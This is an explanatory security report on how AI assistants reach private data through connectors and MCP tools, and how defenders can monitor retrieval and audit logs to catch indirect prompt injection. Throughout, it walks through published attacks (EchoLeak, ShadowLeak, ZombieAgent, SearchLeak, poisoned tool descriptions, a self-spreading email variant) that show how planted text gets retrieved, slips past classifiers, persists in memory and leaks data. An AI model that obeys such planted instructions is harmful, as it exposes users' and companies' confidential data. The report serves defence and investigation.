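# Monitoring what AI assistants retrieve, and through which connectors, to catch prompt injection and misuse before sensitive data is read

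## How an AI assistant reaches private data, and where it can be watched

AI assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude are programs that use large language models to answer requests in ordinary language. In many workplaces, they can also search the user's email, files, calendar and company databases. A connector is the software link through which an assistant reads from or acts on another system. Microsoft offers over 100 ready-made connectors for Copilot, including ones for Dropbox and Salesforce, according to its *Connectors overview*. The assistant usually works with the user's permissions, so it can open whatever the user can.

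This creates two overlapping problems. The first is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the assistant will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The second is connector misuse, in which someone uses a connector to reach data outside the purpose of the access, with or without planted text. Monitoring means watching the path from the request to the data for signs of either, preferably early enough to stop the data from being retrieved.

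Suppose an employee who works on payroll asks her assistant to summarize the week's email from suppliers. One of the messages it fetches, from an address outside the company, tells the assistant to find the salary file and put its contents in a link. She is allowed to open the salary file, but she didn't ask for it. If the assistant complies, it searches the file store, reads the figures and gives her a summary with a link whose web address contains the salaries. Opening the link sends the salaries to the attacker's web server, which logs them. This example is invented, but researchers have reported a roughly similar email attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot, as He, Zhu and colleagues note in *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence against such attacks.

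### Two ways to fetch a document

One way is to search an index that somebody prepared earlier. Software copies the documents ahead of time and turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The assistant's query becomes a vector by the same method. The index then ranks passages by closeness, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the passage vector d:

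cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A score near 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. The few closest passages go into the model's context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. A query about "pay by employee" can therefore retrieve the salary file even if the file doesn't contain that phrase. Microsoft says its index lets an organisation search billions of these vectors, and it combines this search with keyword matching.

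Microsoft calls the connectors that fill this index "synced connectors." They crawl the outside source, check it periodically for changes, and store each item with an access control list of who may see it. When someone searches, the results leave out items that person isn't allowed to open.

The other way is a live connector call, where the assistant queries the source system at the time of the request. Microsoft calls its live connectors "federated". According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, they keep no copy of the data in Microsoft 365, and the source system enforces the user's permissions. They are also newer. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Federated Copilot Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) still listed their general release as in development in August.

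For a defender, the main difference is where the evidence is recorded. The source system handles every lookup made through a live call and can record it. When the assistant uses a prepared index instead, the source system handles only the crawler's earlier requests. The search that finds the salary file happens inside the index, so a security team that watches only the file store would miss it.

### Whose permission the assistant uses

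When an assistant opens a file for someone, it normally uses delegated access, acting on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* stresses that the application and the user must each be authorised. The application needs a scope, a named permission such as Mail.Read or Files.Read, granted by the user or an administrator. The user needs the right to open the particular file. The service refuses the request if the application lacks the scope or if the file is in a colleague's drive that the user can't open.

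The application proves its permissions with an access token, a string that it sends with each request and that lists its scopes. The alternative is app-only access, which Microsoft describes as the application acting only under its own identity. This suits backups and other automation, but it also means that no individual user's rights limit what the application can reach.

Both checks pass in the supplier-email case. The assistant has Files.Read because the employee connected her files earlier, and she is allowed to open the salary file. Neither check tests whether she wanted the file opened today. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier version of the connector standard described next, required explicit user consent before an application exposed user data to a server, but this doesn't help much because a user who connects her file store consents to many future searches at once.

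### How a call travels

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits. Automated builds probably account for a good share of those, so the figure is only a rough guide to use.

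Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the standard's three parts: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the assistant application, which holds the conversation and manages the model. It runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that provides access to a mailbox, file store or database and offers its functions as "tools".

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the order of messages. The client asks the server for its list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the parameters it accepts. The model needs the descriptions to choose a tool. To call one, it gives the tool's name and fills in the parameters, such as "salary" for a file search. The client sends the call, the server returns a result, and the host passes the result to the model, which then continues.

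Several details of this arrangement matter for monitoring:

- The tool description is text written by whoever runs the server, and it reaches the model before any call takes place. The list of tools may also change later.
- The full conversation stays with the host. The file store's server receives a search for salaries, and it gets neither the employee's request about suppliers nor the message that prompted the search.
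- Since the July version, calls over the standard's web transport have to carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway, meaning a checkpoint on the network between client and server, can allow or refuse a call on that basis without parsing its body. The search terms normally stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers learns that a file search took place and not what it was for.
- MCP has no sessions. Each request stands alone, and it is up to the host or the gateway to work out that two calls belong to the same piece of work.
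- A human "should" always be able to refuse a call, and applications "should" show the parameters to the user before they send them. In the language of technical standards that is a recommendation, and an implementation can skip it.

Authorisation is also optional. When a server on the web uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the access token with every request and the server to check that the token was issued only for that server.

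### Why the model follows the wrong person

In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives as part of the user's input. In indirect prompt injection, which matters most for connectors, the attacker has no access to the assistant and instead writes something the assistant will later fetch, such as an email, a shared document, a web page, or a tool description.

For decades, attackers have exploited a similar problem by typing database commands into web forms, which badly written websites then ran. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, which tells the database that a given piece of input is data, so the database never runs it as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there may never be an equivalent for language models. A database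 engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, but a language model takes in one run of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of a word, and at that level there is no such distinction to enforce.

The notation that He and colleagues use for an assistant's working loop makes the same difficulty visible. At step t the context is

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_(t−1), O_1 … O_(t−1))

where T_u is the user's task, each A is an action the assistant has already taken and each O is what came back from its tools. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of this together:

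A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The employee's request is in T_u, and the planted sentence is in one of the O's. Both affect the probabilities of what happens next, and the formula doesn't require the model to treat the request as an instruction and the planted sentence only as information.

Real systems label each message in the conversation with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and developers train models to give the user's words priority. This often works. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, tested five recent models without added protection. The models withstood at least 92.78% of attacks on three test sets with text planted in web pages and other fetched content, but an average of only 62.10% on a test set of planted tool descriptions. Even the higher figure isn't very reassuring, because a sender whose first email fails can send another for free.

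David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but he thinks language models are inherently confusable, and that designers should therefore plan around the remaining risk and be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright.

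### Misuse with no planted text

The simplest case is a stolen access token, which lets whoever holds it query the mailbox or file store without going through the assistant or its model. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a vendor's guide, warns that such a token works until it expires, even if the real user logs out or changes her password. Services that check for revoked tokens can block it sooner, but a 24-hour token is still much more useful to a thief than a 5-minute one.

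If an attacker takes over a connector's server, or the server's operator turns dishonest, the tool can keep its name and description while the code behind it copies everything that passes through. The host would record an ordinary call and result. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* also treats intermediary servers, which pass requests on to another service, as possible confused deputies.

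People also misuse connectors. An employee with overly broad access rights can ask an assistant to find information she would never have come across by clicking through folders. Here the model is doing what its user asked, and no one has tricked it.

A legitimate request can lead an assistant to read sources the user never named. Kumar's example, in *Privacy programs can't see AI connectors*, is a request to summarise what is happening with a customer account, for which an assistant may pull records from several systems. Reading an unnamed source therefore can't be the test for misuse. A better test is whether the task gives the assistant a reason to look there, but that is much harder for software to judge.

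### Five places to watch

Between the request and the loss of data there are five points at which a defender can observe something.

| Observation point | In the supplier-email case | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the context | The planted message arrives with the week's other mail | The host |
| The model proposes a call | The model writes out a search for the salary file | The host |
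| The call goes out | The client sends the search, with the employee's token | The host, a gateway, the server |
| Data returns to the context | The server sends back the salary figures | The server, a gateway, the host |
| Something leaves by an exit | The link carries the figures to the attacker's web server | The host, and the company network if the link opens there |

An exit is any route by which data leaves the user's control: a link, an image request, a message, a shared file.

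The host is the only part of the system involved at every point, so it is the natural place to compare what the assistant is doing with what the user wanted. That comparison is fairly easy for the salary file, because summarising email needs no file search and the tool itself is out of place. He and colleagues distinguish this from attacks that reuse a tool the task already needs, which they consider harder to defend against in general. For example, if the planted message had sent the assistant back into the mailbox to look for a bank letter, the tool would have been the expected one and only the search terms would have looked odd.

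Someone with a stolen token can call the server without going through the host, so the host records nothing. The earliest sign is a call arriving at the server or a gateway in front of it. An altered server is worse, because it copies data behind the connector and the host's records may look normal. A company that monitors only its assistant is exposed to both attacks.

A single tool call can also both retrieve data and send it out. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, from a security vendor, points out that a search tool described as read-only still sends its query to someone. If the assistant already has salary figures in its context and puts them into a web search, the search itself leaks them, and a filter on the final answer would miss it.

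### What counts as in time

It makes sense to count data as read once the system that holds it (the file store or the index) releases it. By that standard, an alarm comes before the salary file is read if it is triggered by the supplier's message, by the proposed search, or by the outgoing call while that call is still being held back.

An alarm after the read but before the exit is a partial success. The figures have left the file store and may already be in the context, but the host can still withhold the link. Someone then has to close or clean the conversation, since the figures could leave later by another route. An alarm after the exit helps limit the damage by prompting staff to cancel tokens, tell the people whose salaries leaked, and find out who else received the same email.

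A gateway might log the salary search before any data is read but let it straight through, and an analyst might get an alert only ten minutes later, after the data has left. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on whether the call has to wait for a decision. An inline check must return that decision before a call or its result goes any further, while after-the-fact detection works from the records of completed calls. ClawGuard, built by Zhao and colleagues, uses inline checks to compare each proposed call with a set of rules before the call runs, and to strip recognisable secrets from the result before the model receives it. Only a check before the call can prevent the salary file from being read, and it delays every harmless search while it decides.

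## How planted instructions redirect retrieval

The supplier's email can expose the salaries only if the assistant fetches the email, the model follows the instructions in it, the salary figures enter the context, and something then sends them out. Since early 2025, security researchers have made this whole chain work against Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the vendors have fixed each flaw after learning of it. The cases differ most in how the sensitive data entered the context. In some, the planted text triggered a new search. In others, the data was already there, so monitoring searches would have revealed nothing unusual.

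### Getting the planted text retrieved

In the payroll example, the attacker can easily get instructions to the assistant, because a request to summarise the week's email retrieves every message from that week, whoever sent it. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers at the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, worked in roughly the same way. The agent works through many sources to write a report. BeyondMachines says victims triggered the attack themselves by asking the agent to analyse their email for ordinary business reasons. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), the attacker's email carried its instructions in tiny or white-on-white type, so the agent could read them but the user probably wouldn't notice.

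Getting into the results of a search is harder. Suppose an index returns the k passages closest to the query vector q. A planted passage d* makes the list only if

cos(q, d*) > s_k(q)

where s_k(q) is the k-th highest score among all the other passages. The attacker writes d* but has to guess q, and can't see the competing passages at all. An email about invoices will probably come up when someone asks about invoices, and not when someone asks about parental leave.

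In January 2025, a team at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attack shows how an attacker can make a planted email more likely to be retrieved. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that an email on one subject occupies a single point in the vector space, so only a few questions land near it. The team therefore wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects. Because an index stores a vector for each passage, that one email had many chances to be close to a question.

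A made-up example shows why this helps. If each section were retrieved for 2% of staff questions, twenty sections that were never retrieved for the same question would together be retrieved for 40%. Ravia gives no actual rate and reports only that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. He also had to assume that Copilot compares vectors in this way, because Microsoft hadn't published the details of its retrieval engine.

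His team also used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to compare a text with a slightly altered copy of itself. The cosine similarity could fall as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score for two short phrases on unrelated subjects. The team expected a language model to understand both copies equally well. If so, a defender can't rely on catching reworded attacks by looking for vectors close to that of a known attack.

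An attacker can also plant a poisoned document in a shared collection, such as a wiki, a team drive or a store of support tickets. The same retrieval condition applies, but the planted passage now competes in the searches of everyone who can open the collection. Permission checks don't help, because the attacker has no reason to restrict who can open the document. A flaw called GeminiJack exposed Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, to this kind of attack. The Hacker News reports that attackers could plant instructions in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email.

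Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a report on a later set of ChatGPT flaws, notes that anything ChatGPT can read through a connector, including mail, tickets and code repositories, can both supply stolen data and carry the attacker's instructions. A security team therefore needs to know who can write to each source the assistant reads, which most companies have considered much less carefully than who can read it.

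Some attacks deliver their instructions without the assistant having to search for them. In one version of ZombieAgent, the victim gives ChatGPT a file that contains the instructions. In two attacks on Copilot, Reprompt and SearchLeak, the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address with a request already filled in. The attacker's text then arrives where the user's own words would normally be, so a filter that checks only retrieved material would miss it.

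### Getting the model to follow it

The model may still ignore the text once it is in the context, and developers usually also put some protection in front of the model. Microsoft ran a classifier that was supposed to stop planted instructions before they reached Copilot's model, but the EchoLeak email got past it. We can't judge the classifier's overall accuracy from one miss. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce.

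The published cases are good evidence that an attack was possible, but they give little indication of how often the model would comply with a random attacker's instructions. Radware's timeline lists a 100% success rate for an improved version of ZombieAgent that it sent to OpenAI in September 2025, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Researchers also tend to adjust an attack until it works and then report it.

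Users are unlikely to report an attack. Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, but the EchoLeak team kept the malicious email out of that list. In a demonstration that the security company Check Point published in September 2026, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while doing a second task in the background.

Planted instructions can also persist after the conversation ends. ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about the user between chats, and OpenAI had limited how it could be combined with connectors, but Radware got past those limits. After the user shared a malicious file once, ChatGPT's memory held two new rules: to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, and to save any sensitive information the user shared.

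With those rules in place, the attacker no longer depends on search to surface the planted email, because the assistant goes straight to it each time. This creates a fairly distinctive pattern, since the assistant fetches the same message repeatedly, even in conversations unrelated to email.

### New retrieval, or data already in the context

We can state the difference between the two kinds of attack exactly using the notation from the previous section. Suppose the planted text arrives in tool result O_j.

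- In an attack by new retrieval, the assistant makes a later call A_k, with k > j, that the user's task T_u gave it no reason to make. The secret arrives in the result, O_k.
- In an attack on data already in the context, the secret is somewhere in T_u or in O_1 … O_j. No further lookup is necessary.

The original payroll example involves a new retrieval, because the employee asked about suppliers and the assistant searched for salaries. If she instead asks how the new salary bands compare with what the personnel department announced, the assistant rightly fetches the salary file and some emails about pay. These include the planted email, because one of its sections is about pay. Every call fits her request, and the attacker only needs the model to put the figures into a link.

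EchoLeak belongs to this second kind. By Ravia's account, it could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, documents Copilot had already fetched, and details loaded at the start, such as the user's name. His team coined the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) didn't think the pattern was new or needed its own term. He is probably right that it isn't new, but anyone deciding which logs to keep needs to know which kind of attack they are dealing with.

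It's easy to confuse an instruction that triggers a new retrieval with one that leaks data the user asked for. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw, write in places that the email could make Copilot access internal files, which sounds like a new retrieval. In their step-by-step description, however, the user asks for the sensitive information and Copilot then puts it into an image address, which matches the discoverers' account. A company that took the looser wording literally might search its file-access records for an odd lookup, find none, and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

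Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) is another case of the second kind. It describes a route to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could use that route to leak messages and files the user had already given ChatGPT.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) is the clearest example of new retrieval, in which the assistant runs a search the user didn't ask for. It describes how one click on a link made Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search look through the victim's mailbox, take the subject line of an email and put it into the address of an image. Subject lines often contain login codes, and the same route could reach meeting details and company files. The attack also got past two safeguards on Copilot's output, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical before fixing it. Varonis tells users that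 if Copilot starts searching their email without being asked, something is wrong.

Reprompt, which Varonis disclosed in January, affected the consumer version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack that could take data without detection. The first instruction, hidden in a link, told Copilot to contact the attacker's server and follow the instructions it sent back. The server might then request a summary of the files the user had opened that day, to take one example from The Hacker News. Each request could depend on Copilot's previous answer, so a defender who read only the first prompt couldn't tell which data the attacker wanted. The attack didn't require the user to have set up any connectors.

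In Check Point's September demonstration, a hidden task read the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the contents to another ChatGPT account. This was also new retrieval. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared with the answer. The label appeared only after the assistant had read the mail.

The remaining cases are harder to classify:

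- In ShadowLeak the user had already asked for an analysis of the mailbox. BeyondMachines describes the agent processing the malicious email along with the legitimate ones and extracting data from them, which could have happened with or without another search.
- The one-time version of ZombieAgent has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT read the inbox for a task the user had set, met the planted email, and sent data out. The persistent version clearly involves new retrieval, because ChatGPT went back to the attacker's email at every message.
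- In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini. The Hacker News explains that an attacker could put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation and wait for the victim to ask about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of a day's private meetings into a new calendar event. If the victim had asked about that same day, a second read may have been unnecessary.

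| Case | Entry point | Connector or source | Data reached | Exit | New retrieval? | Known use by real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email from outside | Microsoft 365 Copilot's access to mail, files and chats | Anything already in the context | Image request | No | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected |
| ShadowLeak (2025) | Email | Gmail, through Deep Research | Mailbox contents | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Unclear | None reported |
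| ZombieAgent, one-time (2025) | Email or shared file | Gmail; other connectors also exposed | Data from connected services | Web requests from OpenAI's servers | Unclear | None reported |
| ZombieAgent, persistent (2025) | Shared file, then stored memory | Gmail | Conversations and stored memories | Web requests from OpenAI's servers | Yes, at every message | None reported |
| Gemini invitation flaw (2026) | Calendar invitation | Google Calendar | Private meetings | New calendar event | Unclear | None reported |
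| Reprompt (2026) | Link | Consumer Copilot; no added connector needed | Personal details, recent files | Requests to the attacker's server | Yes | None reported |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Link | Copilot enterprise search | Mail, calendar, files | Image request | Yes | None reported |
| Check Point's Gmail demonstration (2026) | Prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Gmail | Mailbox contents | Hidden channel to another ChatGPT account | Yes | None reported |

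The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because researchers found all of these flaws and usually can't see whether somebody else used them first. For EchoLeak, Microsoft has at least made a statement, and it can inspect its own service. Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026), a vendor's guide to the Check Point case, says only that no real abuse had been reported when it was published. An attack that makes no unusual lookup would also be easy to miss.

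If the secret is already in the assistant's context, the lookup that fetched it was legitimate, and no rule about lookups would have flagged it without also flagging legitimate work. A defender can then act only where the planted text comes in or where the data goes out. Monitoring connector calls still helps when the data leaves through one. In the Gemini flaw, for example, the data left through a new calendar event, which an assistant has no reason to create when asked about Tuesday's meetings. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in an ordinary answer, so monitoring connector calls would not have caught it leaving.

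An attack that triggers no new retrieval can take only what the user's own work has already brought into the conversation. New retrieval can reach anything the user is allowed to open, which in most companies is far more. The difference shrinks in long conversations, because results from earlier questions accumulate in the context. Starting a fresh conversation for an unrelated task should reduce what a planted email can reach, at least if the assistant doesn't carry the old material over in its memory.

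### Getting the data out

How the data left determined who could notice the loss. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser made the first request when it tried to load an image. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's cloud. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* points out that this made the leak invisible to a company's defences, since nothing passed through its network. ZombieAgent's main version worked the same way. The Gemini attack needed no web request to the attacker, because many companies' calendar settings let the attacker open the new event.

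Blocking one way of sending out stolen data helps, but attackers can sometimes soon get around the block. The Decoder dates Radware's report of ShadowLeak to 18 June 2025 and OpenAI's patch to early August. OpenAI also restricted the web addresses ChatGPT could open, so that it could no longer add stolen data to an address. On 26 September, Radware reported ZombieAgent, which got past that restriction. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. During those twelve weeks, a defence that relied on the restriction alone would have failed against anyone else who had found the same way around it.

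### Instructions in tool descriptions

An attacker can plant instructions in the description of an MCP tool as well as in a document. The model reads each tool's description, so the instructions are already in its context when the user asks a question. They don't have to appear in search results, and they reach everyone who uses the tool.

Microsoft walked through an example in June 2026. A finance team builds an assistant that answers questions about suppliers. It has three connections: the company's own list of approved vendors, Outlook, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The attack then goes like this:

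1. A developer changes the outside server's tool description. The name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now contains a hidden instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the bank-detail check.
2. The new description takes effect at once, because the company hasn't set up its system to require approval for such changes.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about one supplier. The assistant collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the check.
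4. The server returns a believable answer and quietly passes the invoices to the attacker.

This is a new retrieval, and it is fairly conspicuous when compared with the question, because a question about one supplier doesn't require thirty invoices. Yet each step looks legitimate by itself. The company approved the tool, the analyst is allowed to see the invoices, and the data goes to a server that was already permitted. Microsoft warns that default settings may raise no alert. It recommends treating a changed tool description as seriously as a change to the assistant's own instructions, and checking the parameters of outgoing calls for sensitive data.

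The finance team is an illustrative example, but Microsoft says the underlying techniques, which the company Invariant Labs first disclosed in April 2025, were observed in 2026 against a growing range of company assistants. It doesn't name any organisation that lost data.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers and "agent skills", which are packaged instructions that extend what an assistant can do. Of the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% contained code that runs on installation or loading. For flagged skills, those figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

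The 22% is a share of the MCP servers OX had already flagged, not of all MCP servers. Without knowing how many it flagged, nobody can work out how common poisoning is. The comparison between the two kinds of attack is more useful. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss a lot of what OX found, because the harmful part is ordinary language.

Two of OX's other findings show limits to the defence Microsoft proposes. OX found that 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw. Watching for changes works in Microsoft's example, where a good server turns bad, but it can't help when there was never a good version to compare with. OX also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, so outsiders couldn't verify which code was running. A company can read such a server's description before approving it, but has to trust the publisher for the rest.

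Even a server that isn't malicious can extend an attacker's reach. Some MCP servers fetch any web address the assistant gives them without checking where it leads. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city had each fixed a flaw of this type. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five flaws.

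A planted instruction can make the assistant use such a server to reach internal systems that nobody meant to connect. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, and only one of them checked addresses against an approved list. A malicious call would look like a normal request for documentation to a gateway that checks only the tool's name, because the unusual part is the address in the parameters.

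### From one assistant to another

In the cases so far, an attacker reaches one victim or one shared source at a time, but Radware also demonstrated a version of ZombieAgent that spreads. The planted email told ChatGPT to collect email addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server. The server then automatically sent the same malicious email to each address, so the attack could spread without the assistants communicating directly.

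Such an attack keeps growing as long as each compromised assistant compromises more than one other, on average. If each one yields n addresses, and a fraction p of those leads to another compromised assistant, that average is n × p. With 20 addresses, p has to be more than 5%.

That figure may be hard to reach, because each recipient must have connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and must ask it to do something with email, and the model must then follow the planted text. Colleagues are more likely than strangers to use the same assistant, so the risk is probably higher inside one company. Radware showed that the technique works but gives no figures for p. Before the second round, a mail system could detect many near-identical messages from outside going to people who write to each other.

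Check Point's September demonstration involved a more direct link between assistants. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment meant to keep users' sessions separate. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could still share information through the same internal service. The attacker's session could leave a task there. The victim's session picked it up, carried it out with the victim's permissions, and left the result for the attacker to collect. Check Point calls this a "coerced insider".

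The victim's session still needed a first instruction telling it to look for tasks. According to Mynavi News, this could come from a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured). After that, the attacker could send new tasks without planting anything else in the victim's mail or files. A filter on retrieved documents could at most have caught the first instruction, which didn't contain the later tasks. OpenAI shut down the internal service after Check Point reported the flaw, according to Mynavi News. While the service was running, each task that needed mail still required a new Gmail read, and a defender could have checked that read against what the user had asked for.

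## What the records of retrieval and connector calls show

A defender can compare a Gmail read with what the user asked for, as one could have in the Check Point case, only if both were recorded. The records are often in different places. The assistant's host has the conversation, the connector's server has the calls it received, and the mailbox or file store may have its own access log. An investigator has to match these records afterwards, and some of them omit the text people typed.

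### What a usable record holds

For each lookup, the investigator needs to know the user, the assistant, the connector, the search query, what came back, how sensitive it was, and when the lookup happened. She also needs an identifier that ties the lookup to the request behind it, because an employee may have two conversations open at once and she can't rely on times alone to tell which one the lookup came from.

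If the company in the payroll example records everything, the attack might leave the four rows below. Each row names the employee and her assistant and has the same made-up request identifier, R-481.

| Time | Event | Connector | Query or text | Items returned | Sensitivity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | None | "Summarize this week's email from suppliers" | None | None |
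| 09:14:04 | Lookup | Mail | Suppliers, last seven days | 14 messages | General |
| 09:14:09 | Lookup | Files | "salary" | Salary file | Highly confidential |
| 09:14:15 | Answer | None | Summary with a link to an outside address | None | None |

An investigator would probably start with the salary file because of its label. Searching for R-481 brings up the other three rows. The employee's question about suppliers gave the assistant no reason to search her files, and the file search came five seconds after 14 emails entered the context, so one of those emails probably prompted it. After finding that email, the investigator can search everyone's records to see whose assistants also fetched the same message.

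The order of events is a good clue, but it doesn't prove what made the model search. An honest supplier might have mentioned pay, or the model might have made a mistake. The investigator has to read the emails to find out. If the employee had asked about salary bands, both lookups would look normal and only the link would be odd.

A missing column can change the conclusion. Without the query, a search for "salary" looks the same as a search for a supplier's contract that happened to return the salary file. Without the request identifier, the file lookup might belong to other payroll work. If a thief used a stolen token, the file store's log would show a lookup with no matching request in the host's log, but the company would notice this only if it compared the two.

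### The Copilot audit log

Microsoft automatically logs each interaction with Copilot if the company has auditing turned on. One record usually covers a prompt and its response, so the record itself does much of the work of R-481. It gives the user, the time and the application, along with these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Likely value in the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| AccessedResources | The files, emails and other items Copilot accessed for the request | The suppliers' emails and the salary file |
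| SensitivityLabelId | The identifier of an item's sensitivity label | The identifier for "Highly confidential" |
| Action | The kind of access, such as read, create or modify | Read |
| Status | Whether the action succeeded | Success |
| PolicyDetails | Any policy that blocked or restricted access to an item | Empty |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft detected a planted instruction in an item | True or false for the planted email |
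| AISystemPlugin | The plugins involved in the interaction | Empty, or the name of a plugin |

The middle five describe each item in AccessedResources separately, whereas AISystemPlugin describes the interaction as a whole.

The common fields Microsoft lists don't include the search terms or a separate time for each item. An investigator can see that one response drew on both the suppliers' emails and the salary file, which is suspicious, but has to guess which was read first. Without a sensitivity label, the salary file looks no more sensitive in the log than any other unlabelled file.

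AISystemPlugin contains the value BingWebSearch when Copilot used the public web. A record that has both that value and the salary file is worth a closer look, because a web search can send data outside the organization in its search terms. The record doesn't show the search terms.

The XPIADetected field is the most directly relevant to planted instructions. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft says Copilot ignores planted instructions once it detects them, so a true value should usually mark a failed attempt. A successful attack is more likely to leave the value false. For example, the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, so this flag presumably would not have revealed it. A true value is still useful because it identifies the file, so the security team can remove it and look for its author.

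It is also unclear how well the flag covers email. According to the audit documentation, it applies to any resource Copilot accesses, but Microsoft's announcement of the matching alerts in Defender, its security product, mentions only files in SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing company documents. The planted message in the payroll example is an email, so the company can't assume that Defender would raise an alert.

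Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* refers to files stored in Microsoft 365, so it is also unclear how fully the log identifies an item that came through a connector from Dropbox or Salesforce. A company can find out by asking Copilot about a harmless test file in each connected source and then checking the log.

To find every interaction that touched one email, staff using the audit portal have to export the results and filter them by AccessedResources offline, according to Microsoft. Companies that send the log to Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting and searching security records, can write a query instead. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a community-written example, splits each interaction into its separate resources and picks out those that triggered a policy. It also reads a field named ThreadId, which appears to identify the conversation. That would help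 when the secret entered the context several messages before the planted text did.

### Working from records without the text

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating incidents that involve Copilot and its Azure AI services. Microsoft describes the method as a sequence of scope, context and signal. In the payroll case it would go roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The investigator establishes who used the assistant, when, and through which service. Here, it was one payroll employee using Copilot Chat at 09:14.
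2. **Context.** She lists what Copilot accessed, works out what data it may have exposed, and asks whether this fits the employee's normal work. The salary file does fit, because the employee works on payroll. It looks odd only beside a batch of suppliers' emails.
3. **Signal.** She then looks at any alerts, such as a detected injection or an exposed password, in light of what she already knows.

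An investigator who begins with the alerts might find XPIADetected set to false and close the case. Looking at the resources first avoids this, but the method works best when somebody already has a reason to suspect a particular user or time. TechInformed reports that the playbook also includes templates for automatic alerts on jailbreak attempts and suspicious access patterns, among other things. It also reports that Microsoft regards both a jailbreak flag and unusually heavy use as reasons to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

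The playbook also shows how investigators can join records that share no identifier. If an Azure AI model reveals a credential in its response, Defender can raise an alert. Investigators then check whether anyone listed access keys or changed a deployment within an hour of the alert. A match suggests that someone used the credential. This search would miss a thief who waited longer, so Microsoft says staff should deal with the exposed credential whether or not they find a match.

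Other queries in the playbook find assistants that have MCP tools and assistants that people can use without signing in. Those without sign-in are a serious problem for an investigator because the record may not show who used them. The method also depends on the company having several Microsoft security products, including Defender and Sentinel.

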